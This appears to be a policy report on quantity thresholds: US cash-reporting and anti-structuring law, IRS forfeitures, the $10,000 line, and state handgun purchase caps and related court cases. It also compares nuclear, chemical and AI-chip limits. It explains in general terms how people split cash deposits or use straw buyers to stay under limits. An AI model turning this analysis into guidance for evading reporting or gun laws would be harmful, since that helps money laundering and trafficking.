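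The casino lent Ratzlaf a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks. The government never claimed that the cash came from crime. Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him after the judge told them that the government did not have to prove he knew splitting the cash was illegal.

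The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, but at the time the punishment came from a separate section, which applied to anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only having that purpose, so it had to mean that the person knew their conduct was unlawful. The ruling surprised observers because ten of the eleven appeals courts that had considered the question had sided with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

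The government argued that ordinary people do not structure transactions innocently, so intending to avoid a report was wrong enough in itself. Ginsburg replied with the example of a small business owner who knows the tax authorities can see the reports. To reduce the risk of an audit, she takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once. Other people might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The Court also noted that the Treasury had proposed requiring banks to tell customers about the offence, then withdrawn the proposal.

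Congress reversed the result within nine months. In September 1994 it gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Congress only had to change the wording because the Court had interpreted the statute, not ruled that the Constitution required knowledge of illegality. Under the new clause, the owner in Ginsburg's example commits a felony even if she has never heard of the law against structuring.

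### Reports on what happens below the line

Reports filed only on cash transactions above $10,000 miss people who stay below that amount. In 1992 Congress therefore authorised the Treasury to require banks to report transactions they suspect involve a crime. These suspicious activity reports depend more on judgement than on a fixed amount, although most cases have a minimum. For banks it is $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect, and there is no minimum for wrongdoing by the bank's own staff. A series of cash deposits just below $10,000 is a standard reason to file.

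Splitting cash to avoid one report is therefore likely to trigger another. Most police agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the $10,000 line and change their behaviour to avoid it, and many said that these changes make the criminals easier to catch. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Agencies opened reports of suspected structuring more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022.

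Very few people are convicted by comparison. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from TRAC, a Syracuse University research centre that compiles federal court data, lists four convictions for the first part of fiscal year 2026. That count may leave out cases in which structuring was a lesser charge, and investigators often use the reports to pursue other crimes. Even so, most suspected structuring clearly never reaches court.

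A suspicious pattern of deposits is also weak evidence of the customer's purpose. A restaurant that takes in about $9,000 in cash every weekend will make the same deposits as someone splitting a larger sum. Bank staff told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones because they dislike giving the personal details the bank asks for. The bank may then have to report their behaviour as suspicious, in a filing with more detail about them than the original form would have contained.

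Banks risk penalties for failing to report, so they have a reason to file in doubtful cases. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce this defensive filing with FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank need not file merely because one or more transactions are at or near $10,000. The bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity. The regulators said they were clarifying existing duties, not creating new ones, so the guidance does not protect a bank that ignores other signs of evasion.

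### Seizures from shopkeepers

The most serious harm came from civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property without convicting its owner of a crime. To seize a bank account for structuring, agents needed a warrant based on probable cause. To keep the money, the government had to show that structuring was more likely than not. Because it was no defence that the money had been lawfully earned, a pattern of deposits could be enough for a business to lose everything in its account.

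The fullest account is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) branch that investigates financial crime. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, that branch used civil forfeiture to seize assets worth $130.6 million, mainly on the grounds of structuring, which means splitting cash to stay below the reporting line.

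The auditors took a random sample of investigations from the first three of those years. In 278 of them they could tell where the money came from:

| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Money from an illegal source, or some other illegal activity | 26 |
| Lawful money, with tax violations | 21 |
| Lawful money, with no sign of tax violations or any crime except structuring | 231 |

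In the last group, the government kept $17.1 million. Most owners of lawful money ran cash-heavy businesses such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations, similar to the business in Ginsburg's example.

Agents usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. Of 229 interviews, only five included a statement of rights such as the right to remain silent. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation for the deposits, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. In 37 investigations the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a deal over the money. Only one owner with lawful money took her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

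Two incentives may help explain this. Some prosecutors encouraged what officials called "quick hits", in which agents seized the money, settled and moved on to the next case. State and local police who took part in an investigation could also ask for up to 80 percent of what the government kept. They received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases over the four years.

Many of the 231 owners had probably split their deposits to avoid the reports, which was the offence. The auditors thought the patterns in many cases were compelling and might point to tax avoidance, though nobody had established any. But the IRS manual described the forfeiture programme as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the auditors concluded that the branch had not run it that way.

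By then the IRS had changed course. In October 2014 it announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances, and the Justice Department announced a similar policy the following March. The number of investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. Starting in June 2016, the IRS also wrote to about 1,861 owners to say they could ask for their money back, and 454 had done so by the time of the audit.

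Some members of Congress wanted a law because a policy can easily be withdrawn. In April 2017 members of both parties reintroduced a bill to limit IRS forfeitures where there was no other crime, as Money Laundering News (2017) reported. Congress passed a version in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The IRS must also try to notify the owners within 30 days, and they can ask for a prompt court hearing. The Act did not change the offence itself, so a person can still go to prison for structuring lawful money.

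### How much use the reports are

Filers sent FinCEN about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's online portal during that period. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Counting those systems, GAO found that agencies opened fewer than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023. Agencies will open some of the rest later, but after nine years they had opened only 7.6 percent of the reports from 2014.

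These percentages are an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details in a list of search results without opening any. Agencies also use the reports largely as an index to look up people they are already investigating, and an index can be valuable even if nobody looks up most of its entries. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 91 percent called them important to investigations or prosecutions.

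The same survey suggests that agencies could manage with less. An estimated 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. Because police benefit from keeping a free source of information, these answers are stronger evidence than their praise for the cash reports.

There is little direct evidence of results, because few agencies other than the IRS's criminal investigation branch record what the reports lead to. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* gives a 98 percent conviction rate and more than $450 million in forfeitures for the branch's cases that used reports under the Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal 2023 to 2025. But these figures include cases that used suspicious activity reports and other filings, and nearly all of the branch's investigations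 use some report under the Act, so there are few cases without reports to compare them with.

The available figures conflict on how many investigations the cash reports start. The IRS told GAO that about 35 cases a year originated from them between 2020 and 2022. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the Act, cites a share of 9.2 percent of IRS investigations, compared with 11.7 percent for suspicious activity reports. That would be about 240 of the 2,631 investigations Cato estimates for 2025. The practice may have changed between the two periods, but the two sources probably define the origin of a case differently. Even the higher number is small compared with the 20.9 million cash reports received in fiscal 2023.

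Computers may make the unread reports more useful. *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement* (Caballero, Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation that FinCEN announced in December 2025 against more than 100 money services businesses near the Mexican border. FinCEN chose its targets by analysing more than a million cash reports and about 87,000 suspicious activity reports. It issued six notices of investigation, referred dozens of businesses to the IRS for examination and sent more than 50 compliance letters to businesses that might not be following the rules. GAO's figures cover police agencies, so they would not capture such bulk analysis. It is too early to tell how many of the businesses broke the law.

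Reporting costs fall mostly on the banks. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 per report, while some banks and credit unions gave GAO figures between $10 and $81. For the 20.9 million reports filed in fiscal 2023, the total would be about $71 million on FinCEN's figure and between $209 million and $1.7 billion on the figures given to GAO. The $81 figure is almost certainly too high as an average, since large banks file most of the reports and automate much of the work.

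Banks may exempt some customers from cash reporting, such as listed companies and certain established businesses, but they often choose not to. Large banks said that claiming an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing a report. As a result, the database contains many reports on grocery shops, restaurants and petrol stations, and investigators open these reports less often than average.

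### How inflation moved the line

The Treasury's $10,000 reporting line has not changed since 1972, although prices have risen more than sevenfold. GAO calculates that the equivalent sum in 2023 was about $72,880. Inflation has therefore made the rule stricter without any decision to tighten it. It originally covered unusually large transactions, but now also covers the weekend takings of a busy restaurant or the sale of a used car.

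The number of reports rose by 62 percent between fiscal 2002 and 2023. Inflation is not the only possible reason, because software has become better at spotting transactions that belong together. But many transactions lie just above the line, and a modest increase would have removed most of the reports:

| Reporting line | Reports in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | 20.9 million |
| $20,000 | About 7.3 million (65 percent fewer) |
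| About $73,000 (adjusted for inflation) | At most 2.1 million (at least 90 percent fewer) |

Banks generally want a higher reporting line, and most of those GAO interviewed wanted at least $15,000 to $30,000. Privacy groups mostly agree, because they object to a database of lawful transactions and worry that it drives people who rely on cash, including those on low incomes, away from banks.

Law enforcement agencies disagree. An estimated 76 percent told GAO that a higher line would make it harder for them to fight crime. They open 3.4 percent of reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of the rest, but small reports are so numerous that most of the ones they open are for $20,000 or less. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security added that suspects must know about the line to be guilty of structuring, and that a new figure would make that knowledge harder to prove.

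Without access to the discarded reports, nobody can tell how many cases a higher line would lose. GAO recommended that FinCEN study which reports go unused, then cut those by raising the line or widening the exemptions. FinCEN agreed. IRS investigators did not accept that the line could be raised without harming their work.

### Lower at the border, perhaps higher elsewhere

The Treasury can also lower the reporting line in one area for a limited time by issuing a geographic targeting order. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses in parts of the south-west border region to report cash transactions above $200. Businesses sued, and in September 2025 FinCEN raised the figure to $1,000 and extended the order to new areas.

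A further order, in force from 7 March to 2 September 2026, required businesses to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000 within 30 days and to check each customer's identity, even if staff already knew the customer (Policy Risk, *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*, 2026). In January 2026 another order required banks and money services businesses in the two counties around Minneapolis and St Paul to report certain transactions of $3,000 or more, as part of an inquiry into benefit fraud.

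A lower reporting line makes structuring more work. To move $100,000 in cash without a report, a person needs 10 transactions of $10,000 under the ordinary rule, but at least 101 under a rule that starts at $1,000. The lower line also affects people who make small, ordinary transactions, such as a worker cashing a pay cheque, who must show identification each time. Treasury orders that lower the line apply only in areas where the Treasury suspects a particular problem, so they burden fewer people than a lower national line would.

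Other recent US actions would raise reporting thresholds or leave them unchanged. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 plan, effective 9 November 2026, that would have required banks to record international transfers starting at $250 instead of $3,000. In October 2025 Senator John Kennedy introduced a bill that would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000, which on GAO's figures would cut the number of reports by more than 65 percent. According to Congress.wiki's *Streamline Act* (2025), the Treasury would then have to adjust the threshold for inflation every five years. The bill would keep the power to set lower thresholds in particular areas.

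The Treasury could also raise the reporting line, because its own regulation sets the $10,000 figure. Congress told it to review the figure and report by January 2022, but the review was still outstanding in the summer of 2026. In July lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to act. She said the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

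PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that his department was considering a mixture of higher thresholds and credit for banks that have known their customers for a long time. Under such a system, a bank might have to report a $15,000 deposit from a new customer but not the same deposit from someone who had banked there for twenty years. The threshold was still $10,000 when he spoke.

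## Did limits on how many handguns one person may buy reduce trafficking?

American gun law uses both a reporting rule, like the one for cash, and purchase caps, like the ones for cold medicine. Federal law requires dealers to report when they sell several handguns to one person within a few days. A few states also limit most buyers to one handgun in 30 days. Both measures target traffickers, who buy guns where they are easy to get and resell them where they are harder to get.

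The best evidence comes from Virginia, which adopted a limit in 1993. Among guns that police recovered in the Northeast and traced to southeastern dealers, Virginia's share then fell by more than half. It is much harder to tell whether fewer guns reached criminals, because traffickers could buy in other states instead.

### What the report and the cap can see

A licensed dealer who sells two or more pistols or revolvers to one unlicensed person within five consecutive business days must report it to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The dealer must submit the report by the end of the day on which the buyer receives the second gun and send a copy to state or local police. The sale is lawful and goes ahead.

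Each dealer reports only its own sales, so someone who buys one handgun at each of five shops in an afternoon triggers no report. A buyer can also avoid a report by spacing out purchases at one shop. According to Nelson's *Compliance*, a guide for the gun industry's trade body, the five business days are the days when the shop's premises are open. At a shop open Monday to Friday, a person could buy one handgun every Monday without ever triggering a report.

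ATF treats a crime gun that came from a multiple purchase as a possible sign of trafficking, but many multiple-sale reports must involve ordinary buyers. In the mid-1990s, ATF's southern California division reviewed more than 5,700 multiple sales, and only about 18 percent involved three or more guns.

A state cap makes the second purchase illegal. To enforce it, a state needs to track each buyer's purchases across all its dealers, which it can do with the records it already collects for background checks. California's Department of Justice could tell a dealer that a customer had applied to buy another gun in the previous 30 days, and the dealer then had to refuse delivery. In Virginia, dealers called the State Police before each sale, and the police could keep a log of buyers' names and purchase dates for a year.

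Caps on dealers' sales do not cover guns that private owners sell to one another. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a 1997 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of gun transactions, about 2 million a year, took place in this secondary market. Federal law does not require a record when one person without a dealer's licence transfers a gun to another. California extended its cap to most private sales only in January 2025.

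### Straw buyers

Neither a report nor a cap reveals whether a buyer is making a straw purchase, which means buying a gun on behalf of someone else.

Traffickers need straw buyers partly because of a separate federal rule. *Handgun Licensing and Registration* (2000), by the Violence Policy Center, a gun control advocacy group, describes the rule as "a virtual ban on the interstate sale of handguns to private individuals". A New Yorker, for example, could not simply drive to Virginia and buy a handgun.

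Two traffickers got round this in the early 1990s. Owen Francis, who lived in the Bronx, got a Virginia driving licence in 1991 without having to prove that he lived in the state. He bought five cheap handguns, sold them in New York, and was arrested when he came back for four more. Edward Daily hired several people to buy about 150 handguns in Virginia and North Carolina, then traded them in New York for cash and drugs. He made $300 on each small handgun and $600 on each of the more powerful assault pistols.

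A cap would have slowed Daily's method but not stopped it. With five straw buyers, each limited to one handgun a month, he would have needed two and a half years to collect 150 guns. Collecting them in one month would have taken 150 buyers.

Smurfing rings solved the same problem by recruiting buyers, but a straw buyer takes a bigger risk than a smurf. The buyer must pass a criminal record check, and the gun has a serial number that can lead police back to the sale. Virginia also made it a felony to knowingly buy a gun for someone who could not legally have one, with a mandatory five years in prison for more than one gun. But a single gun could bring in about as much profit as a smurf's whole monthly allowance of medicine, or more.

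### Which states adopted caps

| State | Adopted | Later changes | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 1975 | Repealed in 2004 | Police, prisons, security firms, licensed collectors, replacement of a stolen or lost pistol |
| Virginia | 1993 | Repealed in 2012, restored in 2020 | Police, prisons, security firms, replacements, and anyone with State Police approval; since 2020, also holders of concealed-carry permits |
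| Maryland | 1996 | None | Collectors and others with State Police approval |
| California | 1999 | Covered all firearms by 2024; struck down in 2025 | Police, prisons, security firms, film companies, licensed collectors, replacements |
| New Jersey | 2009 | Under challenge in court | Police, and collectors and competitive shooters with approval |

Connecticut has allowed three handguns in 30 days since 2023, a looser version of the same rule.

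The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, opposes limits on handgun purchases. Its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2000), traces the first such law, South Carolina's, to a television report that portrayed the state as the main source of handguns used in New York City crime. According to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996), South Carolina accounted for 39 percent of the guns recovered in New York investigations before its law and 3 percent by 1992.

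That is a very large fall, but it took place over more than fifteen years, and the figures include no comparison with similar states, so they can't show how much of it the cap caused. The same study gives some evidence against critics' fear that caps would push criminals towards stealing guns. Handgun thefts followed similar trends in South Carolina and Virginia from 1972 to 1991, when only South Carolina had a cap.

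### Weil and Knox on Virginia

By the early 1990s Virginia had replaced South Carolina as the state known for supplying trafficked guns. ATF traced 41 percent of a sample of guns seized in New York City in 1991 to Virginia dealers. Guns that cost less than $100 in a shop could sell for $300 to $600 on the street in places with stricter laws. Virginia's cap took effect in July 1993.

Weil and Knox, researchers at the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, a gun control group, tested whether Virginia's one-gun-a-month law worked. They gave their first results to the Crime Commission in *Evaluating the Impact of Virginia's One-Gun-a-Month Law* (1995) and published the journal version, *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, in 1996.

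The researchers used ATF's trace database. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to find out where it came from. ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received the gun, then follows it from one dealer to the next. The trace usually ends at the first retail sale, because private owners who resell a gun do not have to keep records.

The database covered about 295,000 guns, but only 19 percent had the dates the researchers needed. Of those, they left out the oldest purchases and kept the 14,606 guns that came from dealers in eight southeastern states, including Virginia. They grouped these guns by whether they were bought before or after the cap began, and by whether the dealer was in Virginia or one of the other seven states.

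Guns bought after July 1993 had less time to turn up at a crime scene, so a simple count would have shown fewer recent guns from Virginia even if the law had done nothing. Recent guns from Georgia or Florida also had less time to turn up, so the researchers checked whether Virginia's share had changed.

They measured the change with an odds ratio. For guns recovered in five north-eastern states, the calculation is:

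odds before the cap = 1,103 from Virginia ÷ 2,066 from the other states = 0.534

odds after the cap = 142 ÷ 777 = 0.183

odds ratio = 0.183 ÷ 0.534 = 0.34

A ratio of 1 would mean no change, so 0.34 means the odds fell by 66 percent. The 1995 version describes this as a 66 percent fall in likelihood, which is an overstatement, because Virginia's share of the guns fell from 34.8 to 15.5 percent, or by about 55 percent.

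| Where police recovered the guns | Number of guns | Virginia's share before the cap | Virginia's share after | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the US | 14,606 | 27.0% | 19.0% | 0.64 (0.58–0.71) |
| Five north-eastern states | 4,088 | 34.8% | 15.5% | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) |
| New York | 2,991 | 38.2% | 15.3% | 0.29 (0.23–0.36) |
| New Jersey | 729 | 28.7% | 17.7% | 0.53 (0.35–0.80) |
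| Massachusetts | 301 | 18.0% | 5.9% | 0.28 (0.08–0.94) |
| Connecticut | 53 | 34.1% | 33.3% | 0.96 (0.21–4.39) |

Connecticut's confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the result. Rhode Island had only 14 guns, too few for any estimate.

The pattern across places is consistent with the cap having disrupted trafficking. The national figures include guns recovered inside Virginia, many of which local people had presumably bought one at a time. A cap should affect those guns less than guns headed for New York, and the data show a smaller change.

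Changes in other laws do not easily explain the result either. Weil and Knox found no southeastern state that had relaxed its gun laws in a way that would draw buyers from Virginia. In 1994 the federal Brady Act imposed a wait of up to five days on handgun purchases in states without instant record checks. Virginia already had instant checks and was exempt, so the Act should have made it more attractive to traffickers compared with some of its neighbours. Virginia's own rules on proof of identity and residence, which it had also tightened in the early 1990s, are harder to rule out as an explanation.

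### What trace data cannot show

Paul Blackman, a researcher at the NRA, told the Crime Commission that the trace data were worthless for this purpose. He said that police traced guns in fewer than 1 percent of gun crimes, and that fewer than a tenth of traced guns came from investigations of violent crime. Most of the other traces involved illegal possession. In a later paper, Blackman argues that the traced guns are an unrepresentative sample as well as a small one.

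The researchers compared two groups of guns from the same database, so a small or unusual sample could produce the result only if, in 1993, police and ATF had changed how they chose guns to trace in a way that favoured Virginia. Blackman claimed that they had. He said that ATF began many of the traces itself while investigating particular dealers, and that after the cap it moved its attention from Virginia to other states.

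Weil and Knox considered such a bias unlikely because nobody knows where a gun came from until ATF traces it. This is a good argument for guns that police find during arrests, but a weaker one when ATF traces guns sold by a dealer it is already investigating. The Commission noted that Blackman had supplied no data to support his claims, so his account of ATF's change of focus remains possible but unproven.

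He also pointed out, fairly, that nobody had checked whether the traced guns came from multiple sales. If most of them had come from people who bought a single gun, a cap on multiple purchases could not have explained the fall. Weil and Knox also included rifles and shotguns, which the cap did not cover, but including them would probably have made the effect look smaller than it was.

Other trace figures in the Commission's study are less informative because they combine guns bought before and after the cap. Weil and Knox sorted traced guns by purchase date for this reason. The study reports that Virginia fell to eighth on ATF's list of source states, while a State Police appendix ranks it third as a source for New York. In 1994, Virginia was still the largest source of guns traced in neighbouring Washington, D.C., with 29.6 percent.

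### Buyers who went elsewhere

The odds ratio has a more basic limitation, which is that it measures Virginia's share of the guns, not how many there are. Suppose police recover 100 guns bought from southeastern dealers, 35 from Virginia and 65 from other states. If traffickers instead buy 19 of the Virginia guns in Georgia, the split becomes 16 to 84. The odds ratio is then about 0.35, almost exactly the figure for the Northeast, but criminals have as many guns as before.

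If traffickers stopped buying 23 of the Virginia guns and did not replace them, 12 guns from Virginia and 65 from elsewhere would remain, and the odds ratio would be 0.34. The published result is therefore compatible with any reduction in southeastern guns from zero to about 23 percent.

There is some evidence that buyers turned to other states after Virginia's law. The Commission reported that multiple purchases had since increased in Georgia, and that Georgia had become the leading source state in the Southeast. Weil and Knox listed this shift as a question for further research. Their organisation told the Commission that the law did not necessarily reduce the number of guns used in crime, and that criminals had probably had to look elsewhere.

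Displacement may still have some value. Finding new dealers and straw buyers in a state further from New York raises a trafficker's costs, and some traffickers may give up. Weil and Knox recommended a federal cap, which would have left traffickers no state without a cap to move to. But organisers could still have recruited more buyers in each state. According to Blackman, gun-runners had testified that they would respond to Virginia's law this way.

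He also argued that caps deprive investigators of evidence, much as blocking illegal sales of cold medicine did. A trafficker who buys ten handguns at one shop in Georgia triggers a federal report, but ten straw buyers who each buy one in Virginia do not. The cap makes trafficking harder but also removes one of the signs ATF looks for.

### The cost to ordinary buyers

Virginia allowed people to exceed the limit if they applied to the State Police, passed a more thorough background check and had an acceptable reason. In the first two years the police received 830 applications, mostly from collectors, and approved 763. Of the other 67, they rejected 34 because of the reason given and one because of a felony conviction. Applicants withdrew 26, and six had not needed to apply.

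The Commission concluded that the law was not an undue burden, and voted 6 to 2 in committee to keep it. The low refusal rate is weak support for that conclusion, because it doesn't count people whom the paperwork discouraged from applying. Stronger support is that only 6 percent of Virginia's handgun sales in 1990 and 1991 were multiple purchases, so the cap left most transactions unchanged.

### Later research

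More recent studies look at many gun laws together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of purchase caps. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* used ATF traces from 2010 to 2017 and found that states with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer other states and received them from more. This is consistent with traffickers buying where the rules are looser, but a count of laws does not show which ones matter.

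*Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, which covers 2000 to 2019, notes that more guns move between states with strict and permissive laws when those states are close together. It found fewer gun deaths both in states that required buyers to have a permit for every firearm and in neighboring states. This finding supports permit requirements but can't be applied to purchase limits.

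Weil and Knox's study remains the most direct test of a cap. It provides good evidence that Virginia's law changed where traffickers bought their guns, but poor evidence about the total supply, and it did not measure violence.

### Nguyen v. Bonta

On 20 June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down California's law as unconstitutional in *Nguyen v. Bonta*. The ruling did not depend on this evidence. The plaintiffs included two gun shops, several gun rights groups and people who wanted to buy more than one gun a month.

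The court applied the test that the US Supreme Court set in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). A judge first decides whether the text of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to "keep and bear Arms", covers what the law restricts. If it does, the law is presumed unconstitutional unless the government can show that it fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The law need not closely match an old one, but the two must burden gun owners in similar ways and for similar reasons. Judges applying the test do not consider whether the modern law reduces crime.

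California suggested that the Second Amendment protects the possession of only one gun, and the Ninth Circuit replied that "Arms" is plural. The state also argued that limiting how often people buy guns does not stop them from owning several. It relied on another appeals court's decision upholding a delay of up to ten days for background checks. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that law because its delay allowed time for the checks, while delay was itself the purpose of California's law. The court compared the cap to allowing citizens one protest a month. When the judges asked what would stop a government from choosing six months or a year instead, California had no answer.

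The state argued that large-scale trafficking was a modern problem because early gunsmiths made firearms slowly and by hand. The court pointed to colonial laws from the 1600s against selling guns to Native Americans, and to complaints at the time that traders were ignoring those laws. It concluded that modern trafficking differs from earlier trafficking in degree but not in kind.

California also offered old laws as precedents, and a few of them involved quantities. An 1866 Georgia law allowed a special tax on every gun above three on plantations in three counties, but it did not limit how many a person could acquire. The closest match was a rule in colonial Virginia against carrying more than one gun and ten charges of powder near a Native town or more than three miles from an English plantation. That rule did not restrict purchases, and it seems to have lasted only a few years. The court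 said that even a better match would not have been enough, because a single old law does not make a tradition.

Two parts of the ruling suggest that other measures might survive. The court observed that old laws requiring dealers to record their sales placed no burden on the buyer, which favours the federal multiple-sale report. It also objected that California gave ordinary buyers no way to obtain permission for a second gun. Virginia's 1993 law did provide one, although the court did not say this would have saved it. Judge Owens added in a separate opinion that history may support other restrictions on bulk and straw purchases.

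### The other caps in late 2026

The decision binds courts only in the Ninth Circuit, so it left the caps in Virginia, Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut in place. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had already ruled against the city's limit of one pistol registration in 30 days.

New Jersey's cap is the next to face a ruling. Each permit there covers one handgun, and a person may buy only one in any 30 days. The NRA announced in November 2025 that it had joined a challenge by the Firearms Policy Coalition, another gun rights group (NRA 2025). According to the Firearms Policy Coalition's *Struck v. Davenport*, both sides had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial and were still filing arguments on 23 November 2026.

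In July 2026, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey struck down the state's bans on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey's Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles*, 2026). That ruling is on hold while the state appeals (Jersey Vindicator, *New Jersey assault weapons ban remains in effect*, 2026). In June, the Supreme Court used the historical test to rule against two other gun laws and agreed to hear cases on rifle bans (Reason, *Supreme Court Begins Answering Lingering Questions About Constitutional Constraints on Gun Control*, 2026).

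In September, however, a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit voted 6 to 5 to uphold a Hawaii rule that handgun buyers must use their permits within 30 days. The majority considered this a modest procedural burden, according to the conservative site RedState (2026). The ruling does not contradict *Nguyen*, because Hawaii's rule sets a deadline and does not limit how many handguns people buy. But it shows that some judges will accept rules that make buying a gun less convenient.

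New York City has stricter limits, including a 90-day wait between handgun purchases. In November 2026, a federal appeals court revived a challenge to them. Caldwell explains in *NYC Handgun Buyers Win Court Round Against City's Strict Carry Rules* that the court returned the case to a lower court without deciding whether the rules are constitutional. The case also concerns a cap of two registered handguns per person, which is closer to a possession limit than any of the state laws.

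## Which features made these thresholds enforceable, and which let people get round them?

Quantity thresholds differ in whose holdings they add together. A limit of one handgun a month applies to each buyer separately, so a trafficker who wants 25 handguns can recruit 25 buyers. A government that wants plutonium for a bomb gains nothing by dividing it among 25 laboratories, because its safeguards agreement covers all of them. The table compares the regimes on this point and on four other questions that apply to any quantity threshold.

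| Regime | What it counts | Whose holdings it adds together | Over what period | Who keeps the count | What happens below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Kilograms of plutonium or uranium-235 | All of a state's peaceful nuclear activities | About a year, with quicker checks for sudden losses | Plant operators, with IAEA checks | The same duties apply |
| Iran agreement of 2015 | Centrifuges and kilograms of enriched uranium | All of Iran's, with agreed exemptions | Every moment | IAEA inspectors, starting from Iran's inventory | Iran may enrich to 3.67 percent |
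| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Amounts made, processed or used | One plant site | A calendar year | Companies and governments, with OPCW checks at some sites | No site declaration, but weapons use is still illegal |
| US chemical security programme, until 2023 | Pounds held | One facility | Every moment | The facility | No report |
| Cold medicine | Grams of pseudoephedrine bought | One named buyer, across shops that share a log | A day and 30 days | Shops | Anyone may buy, but not for a drug maker |
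| Cash | Dollars paid in or taken out | One person's transactions at one bank | A business day | Banks | No report, but splitting to avoid one is a crime |
| Handguns in Virginia | Handguns bought from dealers | One named buyer, across the state's dealers | 30 days | State Police | The sale goes ahead |
| Draft AI agreement | Computing capacity and memory | Chips in one place or linked by a network | Every moment | Governments and inspectors | Owners may keep chips unmonitored but may not link them into a larger cluster |

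People could accumulate a large amount without ever exceeding a limit on one buyer or one site, whereas evading a limit on a whole country's holdings meant hiding something or turning inspectors away. The draft chip limit falls between these cases. Ten offices with 16 unconnected chips each would comply, but networking them would create a single cluster of 160 chips, so enforcement depends on detecting the connection.

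Eight features could explain why some thresholds worked better than others: few lawful holders, few sellers, a count kept by someone other than the holder, aggregation across sellers, a penalty for deliberate splitting, parts that are useless until recombined, no easy substitute, and a number that governments can revise. Seven older regimes are too few to isolate the effect of each feature, and nuclear safeguards combine most of these features. Comparisons within a single regime are more informative because fewer other things vary.

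### Few holders and few sellers

In 2024 the OPCW inspected 39 percent of the 28 Schedule 1 sites, a far larger share than it inspected of the 4,441 eligible plants making unlisted organic chemicals. This is partly because the OPCW worries more about Schedule 1, not only because there are so few sites. But inspecting the plants at the same rate would have taken about 1,700 visits, far more than the OPCW makes in a year.

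Close inspection is affordable when there are few holders, but those holders may still be dishonest. Inspectors had only one government to deal with in Syria, yet most of the issues with its chemical declaration remained unresolved twelve years after it joined the Convention. In nuclear arms control, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. An earlier safeguards system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest systems' record is encouraging but thin evidence, since they faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

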